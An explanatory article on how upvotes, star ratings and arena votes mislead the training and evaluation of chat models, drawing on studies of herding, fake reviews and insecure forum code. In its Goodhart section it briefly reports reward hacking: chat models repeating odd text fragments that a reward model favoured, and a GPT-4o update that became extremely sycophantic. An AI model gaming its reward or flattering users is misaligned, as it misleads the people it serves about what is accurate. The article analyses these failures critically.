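# Vote scores as a measure of helpfulness: how upvotes, ratings and public votes mislead the training and evaluation of chat models

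## What is a vote score, and why might it stop measuring helpfulness?

A vote score is any number that combines people's quick approvals, such as the upvotes on a forum answer, the average stars on a restaurant's page, the share of chatbot users who click a thumbs-up, or the rating of a chat model on a public leaderboard. Vote scores cost very little to collect, and the companies that build chat models use them both to train the models and to decide which of two versions is better. The companies want to know how helpful the answers are, but measuring helpfulness directly is slow and expensive, so they use the vote score as a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for it.

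Suppose a cook has a cake recipe for a 9-by-13-inch pan but owns only a 9-inch round one, and asks two chat models whether the swap will work. The first answer explains in two plain sentences that the round pan has only a little over half the area, so the cook should make a smaller batch. The second opens with a compliment, lists bullet points under a bold heading, and wrongly states that the two pans are the same size (the circle covers about 64 square inches, the rectangle 117). A cook who doesn't remember how to work out the area of a circle has no quick way to spot the error, and may vote for the second answer.

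The wrong answer won in at least one real case. Surge AI, a company that sells human judgments of AI answers, describes a vote on the website LMArena, since renamed Arena, in which a visitor preferred the answer that equated the two pans. Surge AI thinks that answer won because it looked more confident. The company reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them, but it has an interest in that finding because it sells the careful alternative. Its explanation fits an older result from paid annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that they trusted assertive answers more and caught fewer of the factual errors in them.

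### Four kinds of vote score

| Kind | What a person does | The resulting number | Where it meets a chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net upvotes | Clicks up or down on a forum post | Ups minus downs | Training data: developers pick out high-scoring answers, or pair a high scorer with a low one |
| Star average | Gives a grade, often from 1 to 5 | The mean grade | Reward: raters grade a model's answers, and the grades steer its training |
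| Reactions | Clicks a thumb or a heart under an answer | The share of positive clicks | Reward, and the test before a release |
| Head-to-head votes | Picks the better of two answers | A win rate, or a rating worked out from wins | Reward, and public rankings |

These numbers can mislead in different ways even when everyone votes honestly. Net upvotes grow with the size of the audience. An answer with 400 upvotes and 100 downvotes scores 300, while one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes scores only 20, even though every voter liked it. A star average ignores the number of voters, so two enthusiasts can give a product a 5.0. Reactions come only from people who bother to click. Head-to-head votes avoid the problem that one person's four stars are another person's three, but they don't measure whether either answer was good, so a wrong answer can win against another wrong answer.

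An arena is a website that collects head-to-head votes on chat models and turns them into a public ranking. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, describe Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. A visitor types a question and gets answers side by side from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation for several turns before voting for one model or declaring a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Zilinskas and colleagues state that the rankings measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, adds that some visitors may not read both answers carefully before they vote.

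### What helpfulness is, and what it costs to judge

Helpfulness here means how well an answer serves the person's real need, judged with full information and enough time to check it. The cook really needs a cake that stays in the pan. If the cook had voted after baking, with batter on the oven floor, they would probably have voted the other way. Helpfulness as defined here depends on that later, better-informed judgment.

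Getting such verdicts in bulk takes much more work than collecting clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a project that collected human judgments for training, instructed annotators to search the internet whenever they were unsure whether an answer was correct. They should also notice when a question rests on a false premise and prefer the answer that pushes back on it. If nobody can answer the question definitively, they should prefer the answer that expresses uncertainty.

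Even people who set out to judge answers miss errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with pairs of long factual answers, planting one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, in one answer of each pair. Three annotators judged every pair. They called a tie 18% of the time, and when they did choose, they chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time. Overall, roughly 63% of the judgments were right, 19% were wrong and 18% were ties. Human comparisons therefore carry information about accuracy, since right choices outnumbered wrong ones by more than three to one. But almost a fifth of the judgments went to the answer with the planted errors, even though the edits were meant to leave no difference in style that could distract the annotators.

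People sometimes can't tell until much later whether a reply helped them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise chat models for people's well-being, objects to models that mainly please the user in the next turn when the subject is how to live. It accepts immediate preference as a reasonable goal for coding, summarising and retrieval. This distinction seems right as a first approximation, because a programmer often finds out within minutes whether the code runs, while someone who asked whether to leave a job may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

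The full verdict is so hard to obtain that anyone who wants to know whether a vote score can be trusted has to compare it with an independent measure on a smaller sample, such as an expert's review, a laboratory test or a checked fact.

### From votes to ratings

A pile of wins and losses isn't yet a ranking, since some models face stronger opponents than others. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one rating. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

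P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the ratings matters. With no gap, A wins half the time; with a gap of 1, A wins 73% of the time. To find the ratings, a computer searches for the set of values that makes the recorded wins and losses as probable as possible.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the top model on Arena won 58% of its contests against the model in 20th place, compared with the 50% expected in an even match. Rearranging the formula gives a − b = ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Arenas publish ratings on a stretched scale on which, as Zilinskas and colleagues explain, a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. On that scale, 0.32 is about 56 points.

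The formula doesn't account for why people vote as they do, so a model that wins by being right can get the same rating as one that wins by being charming. For this reason, a and b are best read as measures of how good the models are at winning votes.

### How votes train a model

In training, developers mostly do not use votes directly. OpenAI, in a post from the period of its GPT-3 model, explains why. Questions like how helpful a response is require people to check things carefully, and training needs far more verdicts than people can give. So the developers train a second model to predict the verdicts. The steps go like this:

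1. Developers collect prompts and have the chat model write two or more answers to each.
2. A person compares the answers to a prompt and picks the better one.
3. The developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They use the Bradley–Terry formula again, with answers in place of competitors. Say the reward model scores the person's chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 1.2. The formula then gives only a 27% chance to what the person actually did, and the training procedure makes a large correction, pushing the first score up and the second down. Had the scores been the other way round, the chance would have been 73% and the correction much smaller.
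4. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats a great many times. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the model it started from.

A simpler method, called best-of-n, leaves the chat model unchanged. It samples n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. In OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that searched the web, choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning.

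No person reads anything in step 4. By then the developers have substituted approval for helpfulness and predicted approval for approval, and each substitution can go wrong separately. OpenAI's post deals with the gap between the reward model and human preferences, but sets aside the possibility that the preferences themselves fail to measure what people care about. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model's score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs in use. He adds that training on this score has still made chatbots better, including at mathematics and programming.

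Companies use votes again just before release, in an A/B test. The company gives the new version to a random group of users, keeps the rest on the old one, and compares how the two groups react. Suppose 78% of reactions to the old version are positive, compared with 81% for the new one. Because users were assigned at random, the company can attribute the difference to the new version, provided there are enough reactions to rule out luck. But it can't tell from the test whether the extra three points came from better answers or more flattering ones.

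### Goodhart's law, and two ways for a score to fail

The standard example of this problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, reports that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that any pattern observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

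The better-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Goodhart has since called his original remark "a throwaway line in a speech", in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*. The law is a good reason to check a particular score, but nobody can use it to predict how badly that score will fail.

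The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related law independently, and probably earlier. His version is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers.

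Campbell thought achievement tests were perfectly good indicators under normal teaching, which makes the Texarkana case different from the cake pan. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes between a metric that is too loosely connected to its goal and people exploiting the gap between the metric and the goal. A vote score can likewise be a poor measure of helpfulness before anyone tries to raise it, or a fair measure that fails because someone does.

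*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that votes can be a poor measure of helpfulness. It collected 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians, who picked the better of two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness and for accuracy, with any score below zero counting as a clinically meaningful failure. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first on votes but failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and on accuracy in 18.4%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last on votes and failed in 6.8% and 0.0%, respectively. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the models did not all face the same cases and the wide margin of error on Llama's average accuracy suggests it received few ratings. Even so, the vote ranking is hard to read as a safety ranking. A lack of expertise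 among voters can't explain the difference, because clinicians also gave the safety scores.

A vote score can also stop measuring helpfulness when a chat model is trained to raise it. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare fragments of text, which no voter had asked for, because a quirk of the reward model's training made it score them highly. The reward model may have predicted votes quite well on ordinary answers, but reinforcement learning led the chat model to produce unusual ones. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as this kind of collapse, caused by optimisation itself, and distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Reward hacking means raising a score through features that earn approval without serving the score's purpose. Its most familiar form in chat models is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear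 at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic.

The two failures are hard to separate because most chat models have already been trained on human approval before anyone tests them. Some of what Elhassan and colleagues measured may result from earlier training of this kind. But the distinction still affects how researchers check votes. They can test whether votes are a poor measure today by comparing them with an independent measure. A good result doesn't carry over to a model that is then trained on the votes, so they have to repeat the comparison on the new model's answers. The failures also make each other worse. A mild preference for long answers among voters adds only a small error to a ranking of models that nobody has trained to win votes. Training on those votes, however, pushes a model toward longer answers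 for everyone, including people who asked a one-line question.

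## What moves a vote score besides the quality of the answer?

Even if every voter is sincere, no seller buys fake reviews and no developer trains a model on the score, an answer's score still depends on how many people saw it, how earlier voters voted, who bothered to vote and what those people could check. Most of the evidence on these influences comes from forums, shops and review sites, because they collected votes for years before the public could chat with a language model.

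### Who sees an answer, and when

An answer's score depends on how many people see it. If one reader in fifty upvotes an answer and nobody downvotes it, 5,000 readers will give it a score of 100, and 500 readers will give the same answer a score of 10. Sites that sort by score widen the gap, because a high score moves an answer up the page, where more readers see it. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments under a post by default. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, point out that popular posts often attract thousands, so many comments never reach a reader who could judge them. An answer posted a day after the question has a similar problem, even if it is the best one, because it usually starts below answers that already have votes.

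Glenski and Weninger also describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, in which people read and rated posts under several orderings. When the most popular posts came first, small early differences in votes led to very inconsistent final scores. A random order produced the least biased ratings, but it made people go through many uninteresting posts, which is presumably why few sites use one.

Position may even change how people vote on an answer once they have read it. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, studied 120 communities on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. They model the chance that a vote is positive as

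P(upvote) = 1/(1 + exp(−(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here q is the quality of the answer, R summarises how positive its earlier votes were, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. A computer estimates λ, ν and β, the strengths of the three outside influences, from the order in which votes arrived. If all three were zero, votes would depend on quality alone. If λ and ν were zero and β were 2 (an invented value), an answer with q = 0 would get an upvote from 73% of its voters in first place and 55% in tenth. The estimate of q also includes the effect of anything the formula leaves out, such as a charming tone, so it is closer to a measure of how well the answer would do with voters in a fair position than of how helpful it is.

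### One planted vote

Most sites show people the current score before they vote, and seeing it may change how they vote. Ordinary voting records can't settle whether it does, because comments with many early upvotes often get many later ones, and that would also happen if the comments were simply good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this by working with a social news site to randomly give each new comment one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no vote. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, which users rated 308,515 times, according to Gizmodo's *How Upvote/Downvote Sites like Reddit Breed Irrational Herd Behavior*.

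The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. The advantage then grew, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some viewers added their own downvotes while others upvoted to correct the fake one, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

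A planted upvote could attract more people who like to upvote, or it could change what the same people think of a comment. The researchers tracked when the same users upvoted, downvoted or abstained across many comments. Taylor reports that the fake votes drew more people into voting, but the researchers found little sign that these votes drew in a different kind of person. The share of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from a single automated vote changing people's opinion of a comment. The herding was stronger in threads about politics, business, and culture and society than in threads about economics, IT or general news.

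Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, and their results only partly agree. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and recorded its score four days later. The program did the same for comments. Across 93,019 posts, one planted upvote raised the final score by 11%. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* gives the average score of those posts as a little over 32, so one planted upvote added about three points. Upvotes on comments had no clear effect on the average score. Downvotes lowered the final score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, whereas Muchnik and colleagues had found that users offset planted downvotes.

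A likely reason for the disagreement is that Reddit sorts by score, whereas the site in the earlier experiment sorted comments by time. On Reddit a downvoted comment moves down the page, and the people who might have corrected the vote never see it. But Reddit scores are so uneven, with a few items collecting thousands of votes, that any average is unreliable. Waiting up to an hour before planting the vote made no significant difference for posts, which surprised the researchers.

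An effect of 11% or 25% can easily reverse the order of two comments that are about equally good, and the top of a popular page is often full of such comments. It won't lift a poor comment above one that readers like twice as much.

### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) gives a better idea of what herding does to a whole ranking. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the researchers split this group at random into eight "worlds". Every world began with zero downloads and showed only its own counts,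 so the experiment produced eight separate download histories for the same songs.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts. Better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who saw no counts, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular.

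The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid, randomly ordered for each person, and then in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The column made the results more unequal and less predictable. This fits the evidence on page position, because people saw the most popular songs first and also saw that they were the most popular. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers showed 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking as if it were real. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

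"Quality" in these experiments means popularity among people who choose without seeing others' choices. The experiments measure how far visible counts distort a crowd's taste, but they can't show whether that taste is good. They suggest that a public score separates the best items from the worst fairly well but ranks the ones in between badly. An arena avoids most of this distortion because its visitors can't see how earlier visitors voted.

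### Who bothers to vote

A vote score depends on who chooses to vote. Low (2016), in *User Ratings Are Unreliable*, reposts an article by the journalist Cathleen O'Grady, who explains that people tend to write reviews when they have had a very good or very bad experience. Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle. 200 love it and would give it five stars, 700 think it is all right and would give it three, and 100 hate it and would give it one. The average opinion is 3.2 stars. If half of the people with strong feelings leave a rating, but only 2% of the others do, the page will show 100 fives, 14 threes and 50 ones, for an average of 3.6. Readers would also think that the kettle divides its owners, when most of them have no strong feelings about it.

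A site's rules can also limit who votes. On Stack Overflow, users need 15 reputation points to upvote an answer and 125 to downvote one, and they earn points mainly from other people's upvotes. A beginner who tries an answer and finds that it doesn't work often can't vote on it, even though that vote would be the most informative.

### Tone and agreement with the group

Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, estimated how the wording of a post affects its votes, using 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities and holding constant the community, the timing and the author's record. Posts that opened a broad discussion had 43% higher odds of a high score than posts that asked for help with a narrow problem. If the request for help had a 10% chance of a high score, the discussion post would have about a 14% chance. Each standard deviation of readability raised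 the odds by 40%. Posts full of questions had 30% lower odds, toxic posts 5% lower and posts by newcomers 6% lower. Tentative wording also reduced votes.

Some of these preferences, such as the one for clear posts, are good for readers. The penalty for tentative wording is more worrying, because a writer who isn't sure ought to sound unsure. The instructions in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured honest uncertainty, but Reddit's voters seem to lean the other way. The estimates assume that the researchers measured everything relevant, and a more interesting topic could explain part of the apparent effect of wording. The estimates also cover posts that start a thread, so they may not apply to replies.

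The kinds of replies that earn approval vary a lot between communities. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and found that in-jokes, casual humour and personal experience can all attract votes, and that features which help a comment in one kind of community often hurt it in another. Ranking the comments by how little toxic language they contained identified the high-scoring ones no better than chance. At *The New York Times*, readers recommend comments that include partisanship and incivility, according to Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments*.

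People also reward opinions that resemble their own, even when they are asked about something else. Amazon asked readers of each review "Was this review helpful to you?" and displayed the result, such as "26 of 32 people found the following review helpful". Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009), in *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, collected more than four million reviews of about 675,000 books and studied the 1,008,466 reviews with at least ten of these votes. The further a review's star rating was from the book's average, the smaller the share of voters who called it helpful. This share fell more for reviews below the average than for reviews equally far above it.

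To test whether people with unusual opinions simply write worse reviews, the researchers compared 8,313 pairs of nearly identical reviews posted under different products. When one copy's rating was clearly closer to its product's average than the other's, that copy usually got the larger share of helpful votes. In one pair, the reviewer complains that a set of songs for learning Chinese will give the listener a migraine, and 26 of 30 voters found this helpful. The same complaint, with "Korean" in place of "Chinese", appears under a sister product, where only 7 of 11 voters found it helpful.

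Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues considered whether voters prefer one copy of a review because the same words are true of one book and false of another. They reject this explanation as inconsistent with their results, though they did not measure the books' quality directly. Their findings on divisive books are hard to explain except by voters' own opinions. When a book's ratings varied widely, reviews close to the average got fewer helpful votes than reviews on either side of it. This dip would not be expected if voters were rewarding accuracy or conforming to the average.

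The researchers show that a simple model produces the dip. Each voter has an opinion of the book and approves of reviews whose star rating is close to it. Voters come from two camps, so the share who approve of a review with x stars roughly follows

h(x) = p·f(x) + (1 − p)·g(x)

where p is the proportion of fans, and f and g describe how opinions are spread among the fans and the critics. Say that 70% of voters are fans with opinions around 4.5 stars and 30% are critics with opinions around 1.5. The average is 3.6 stars, and hardly anyone holds that view. The researchers prove that h has a single peak when the camps are close together and a dip between them when they are far enough apart. A balanced review of a divisive book therefore pleases neither camp, although a buyer who doesn't yet know which camp they will join may need that review most.

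### Small numbers

A score from a handful of voters depends heavily on luck. An answer with 3 approvals out of 3 has a perfect record, and one with 90 out of 100 doesn't, yet few people would trust the first record more. The Wilson lower bound, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, turns that intuition into a number. It gives the lowest approval rate among all potential voters that is still reasonably compatible with the votes so far:

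lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of approvals (not the p in the book model), n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval.

With 3 of 3 approvals, p is 1 and the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 3/6.84, or about 0.44. With 90 of 100, it gives (0.900 + 0.019 − 0.062)/1.038, or about 0.83. A site that sorts by the lower bound would rank the second answer far above the first, which would need 19 approvals and no objections to overtake it. The bound can also correct a ranking that net upvotes get wrong. An answer with 400 upvotes and 100 downvotes has a net score of 300 and a bound of 0.76, while one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes has a net score of 20 and a bound of 0.84.

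The formula assumes that the voters are a random sample and that each decided independently. Of the influences in this section, it corrects only for luck. If the first voter swayed the next ninety-nine, the bound will make the score look far more certain than it is.

Shoppers don't seem to make even a rough correction of this kind. In *Navigating by the stars* (2016), de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein compared star ratings with product tests and found that people rely heavily on the average rating whether or not enough people have voted to make it informative. Their main result concerns how useful the average is even when enough people have voted.

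### Stars against product tests

De Langhe and colleagues compared average ratings on Amazon with scores from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products side by side. They covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors, where buyers broadly agree on what makes one product better than another. If one product has a higher user rating than another, there is only a 57% chance that it also performs better in the tests, compared with 50% for a coin toss, according to *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), a summary from the lead author's university. If both scores follow bell curves, 57% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

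A shortage of voters explains some of this. The Fiscal Times reports that the data set held 344,157 ratings, which works out to about 270 per product. But many products could still have had only a few, and de Langhe and colleagues found that the samples were often too small to be informative.

The paper appeared with three commentaries, and people make the same arguments about votes on chat models. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, were not surprised by the low correlation. They pointed to unresolved statistical issues, differences between consumers and the contexts in which they use products, and changes in ratings over time. They also questioned why the low correlation should matter, since shoppers consult several sources and decide more efficiently when those sources are less correlated. Itamar Simonson asked whether objective performance matters at all, and Robert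 Kozinets noted that the study covered only a narrow part of consumer experience. In their reply, *Star Wars* (2016), de Langhe and colleagues accepted Kozinets's point, defended the importance of objective performance, and argued that Winer and Fader had misunderstood their goals.

Winer and Fader are right that a second source helps most when it adds something new. But a low correlation with *Consumer Reports* can't show that stars do this, since random numbers would have a low correlation with it too. Finding out whether stars carry other useful information requires comparing them with a third measure. De Langhe and colleagues used resale prices, reasoning that reliable products hold their value. Average ratings didn't predict resale prices, and *The Fiscal Times* describes the ratings as a poor predictor compared with *Consumer Reports* scores. Resale prices are an imperfect measure,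 but this result counts against the idea that stars capture a kind of quality that laboratories miss.

Simonson's question matters more for some products than for others. If a buyer wants a kettle that looks nice, other owners' opinions may be the best guide. But a smoke alarm has to detect smoke, whether or not its owner likes it. The owner of a bike helmet learns on the first day whether the strap chafes, but will probably never learn how well the shell absorbs a crash. Much of the gap between star ratings and test results in these categories may exist because owners rate the parts of a product that they can experience.

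Price also affects star ratings, though researchers disagree about the direction. De Langhe and colleagues found that expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than their test scores justified. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes six later studies in which people judged higher-priced products more harshly because they expected more for their money. Both could be true if people favor famous brands but are suspicious of a high price on its own. Either way, ratings reflect both quality and price, and readers tend to take them as a measure of quality alone.

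### Votes for insecure code

Programmers who vote on Stack Overflow have some expertise and can run the code in an answer before they judge it. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) tested whether these programmers give secure code higher scores. They collected answers that used Java security functions, kept the snippets that appeared more than once in similar form, and labelled each by hand against a fixed list of known weaknesses. This gave them 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

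| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views | 18,713 | 36,508 |

The insecure answers scored nearly three times as high as the secure ones, but they also had almost twice as many views. If both groups had received the same approval per view, the extra views alone would have raised the score from 5 to about 10. Exposure could therefore explain roughly half of the gap, though Stack Overflow counts views for a whole thread, and a few famous answers can dominate an average.

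The other signals on the site were no better. The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted, and 239 of the 536 accepted answers in the sample (45%) were insecure. The share was the same in the whole sample, so acceptance did not help readers identify secure answers. Of 72 answers from "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, 26 were insecure.

The researchers applied one list of weaknesses to answers from 2008 to 2017, so some of the older code may have looked acceptable to the people who first voted for it, but that doesn't explain the votes for the worst examples. When a program connects to a server, it should check the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity. If the check fails, the connection stops with an error. One popular kind of answer removes the error by making the program accept every certificate. The asker sees the error disappear,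 so an upvote seems deserved. But the program will now also accept an attacker's certificate, and nothing on the screen shows this. Of the 505 answers about secure connections, 355 were insecure. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that traced insecure snippets from Stack Overflow into 196,403 Android apps.

### When the crowd gets it right

Crowds sometimes match or beat experts. Glenski and Weninger cite Francis Galton's finding, more than a century ago, that the median guess of a group can be more accurate than experts' estimates. In his best-known example, visitors to a livestock fair wrote down their guesses of an ox's weight, and the median guess came within 1% of the truth. The visitors guessed separately, the question had a definite answer, and most of them had no reason to prefer a heavier ox. Votes on a forum usually lack at least one of these advantages. Head-to-head comparisons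 of chat answers keep more of them, and the annotators who judged answers with planted errors were right far more often than wrong.

Crowds and experts also sometimes appear to disagree because they mean different things by "helpful." Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues discuss a 2007 study by Liu and others, in which annotators graded 4,909 digital camera reviews by how thoroughly each covered the product. The grades did not match Amazon's helpfulness votes well. One review warned of a noticeable delay between pictures but called the camera otherwise competent for its price. The annotators rated it only "fair," though five of six Amazon voters had found it helpful. The voters' judgment is reasonable, because a shopper can be grateful for one decisive fact in a review that covers little else. An independent measure is a fair test of votes only if it measures what the reader needed. The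 two annotators also disagreed with each other, putting 12.5% of the reviews into different categories despite using the same written standard.

Voters' ability to check an answer themselves looks like the best single predictor of whether they agree, though the evidence is indirect. Liu, Wang and Lee found that members of Stack Exchange's mathematical communities often vote with the majority but pay less attention to what is trending. They attribute this to the fact that mathematical answers can be proved. In politics and philosophy communities, they found that members conformed little and responded strongly to popular discussions. Agreement among mathematicians needn't be herding, since people who each check a correct proof will vote the same way. However, the study has no separate record of which answers were correct.

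The Stack Overflow results suggest that the prediction should apply to each property of an answer separately. A programmer finds out within a minute whether the code runs, so a high score is probably decent evidence that it does, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this. The same programmer may never find out that the code lets attackers in, and the scores didn't show which answers were secure, even though thousands of professionals had voted.

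## What happened when sellers and recommendation systems were rewarded for scores?

Programmers on Stack Overflow lose little when an answer gets few votes, but a hotel, freelancer or video maker can lose income from a low score, because customers and ranking software use scores to choose among them. This gives them a reason to try to raise the score itself, and when they do, a score that was a fair guide can become a poor one.

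### Fake reviews of hotels and restaurants

A competent fake review looks like a real one, so researchers can't count the fakes directly. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, instead compared two travel sites. Anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore required a paid booking and left a credit card record.

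For each of 2,931 hotels, the researchers calculated

D = share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor − share of five-star reviews on Expedia

A high D does not prove cheating by itself, since the two sites may attract different travellers. The researchers therefore compared D between hotels with strong and weak reasons to cheat. A company with many hotels risks its reputation at all of them if one manager posts fake reviews, while the owner of a single independent hotel has less to lose and keeps all the profit. D was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owner had several properties. Together, the two gaps come to about seven extra five-star reviews on a page with 120 reviews, the sample average.

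Owners can also post fake negative reviews of nearby hotels. The researchers repeated the comparison for one- and two-star reviews, and estimated that a hotel close to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews on TripAdvisor than a hotel with no neighbour within half a kilometre.

Mayzlin and colleagues could not rule out that the five-star result arose because TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more, rather than because of fake reviews. The negative reviews are harder to explain without faking, since travellers have no obvious reason to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. Both figures measure differences between kinds of hotel, so they leave out any faking that all hotels do equally.

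In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurants on Yelp, which uses software to filter out suspicious reviews. They treated the filtered reviews, roughly 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fraud. These reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, for independent restaurants and for those with more close competitors. The 16% figure is an imperfect measure of fraud because the filter can remove honest reviews and miss fake ones.

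### Buying five stars on Amazon

Expedia's safeguard works because a booking costs money. On Amazon, sellers got around this kind of safeguard by refunding reviewers. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and followed about 1,500 products they found there. The seller posts a photo of the product and some search words. The reviewer finds the product on Amazon, buys it, waits about ten days, posts a five-star review and receives a refund through PayPal. Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered an extra payment, on average $6.24. On a typical day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, each with around 568 new requests. That is about 13,000 requests a day, including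 some double counting.

The researchers also worked out when a fake review pays for itself. Say a lamp sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the $25 plus sales tax and the PayPal fee, and gets the $25 back from Amazon minus an 8% commission. With the cost of the lamp, each review costs about $19.40. Each genuine sale earns $8 after the commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. In general,

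break-even sales = (1 − m + t + c) / (m − c)

where m is the seller's margin as a share of the price, t is the tax and PayPal fee, and c is Amazon's commission. If the lamp cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 extra sales. Assuming that the cheaper lamp is also the worse one, the seller with the worse product gains more from buying reviews.

The purchases worked for a while. In the weeks after a seller started recruiting, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Sales rose too, but many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used the events of March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. They identified 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around that time and so got little benefit from it. The sales rank of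 these products, where a lower number means more sales, worsened by about 22%, while the rank of products whose sellers recruited at other times improved by about 16%.

None of this shows whether customers were harmed. A good new product starts with no reviews, and buying a few might get it noticed. Sherry He and colleagues cite theoretical work by Chrysanthos Dellarocas in which, under certain conditions, the best sellers buy the most fake reviews and customers end up better informed. The early Amazon data seem compatible with this, because the products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers, slightly above their competitors, though earlier campaigns may have inflated that average.

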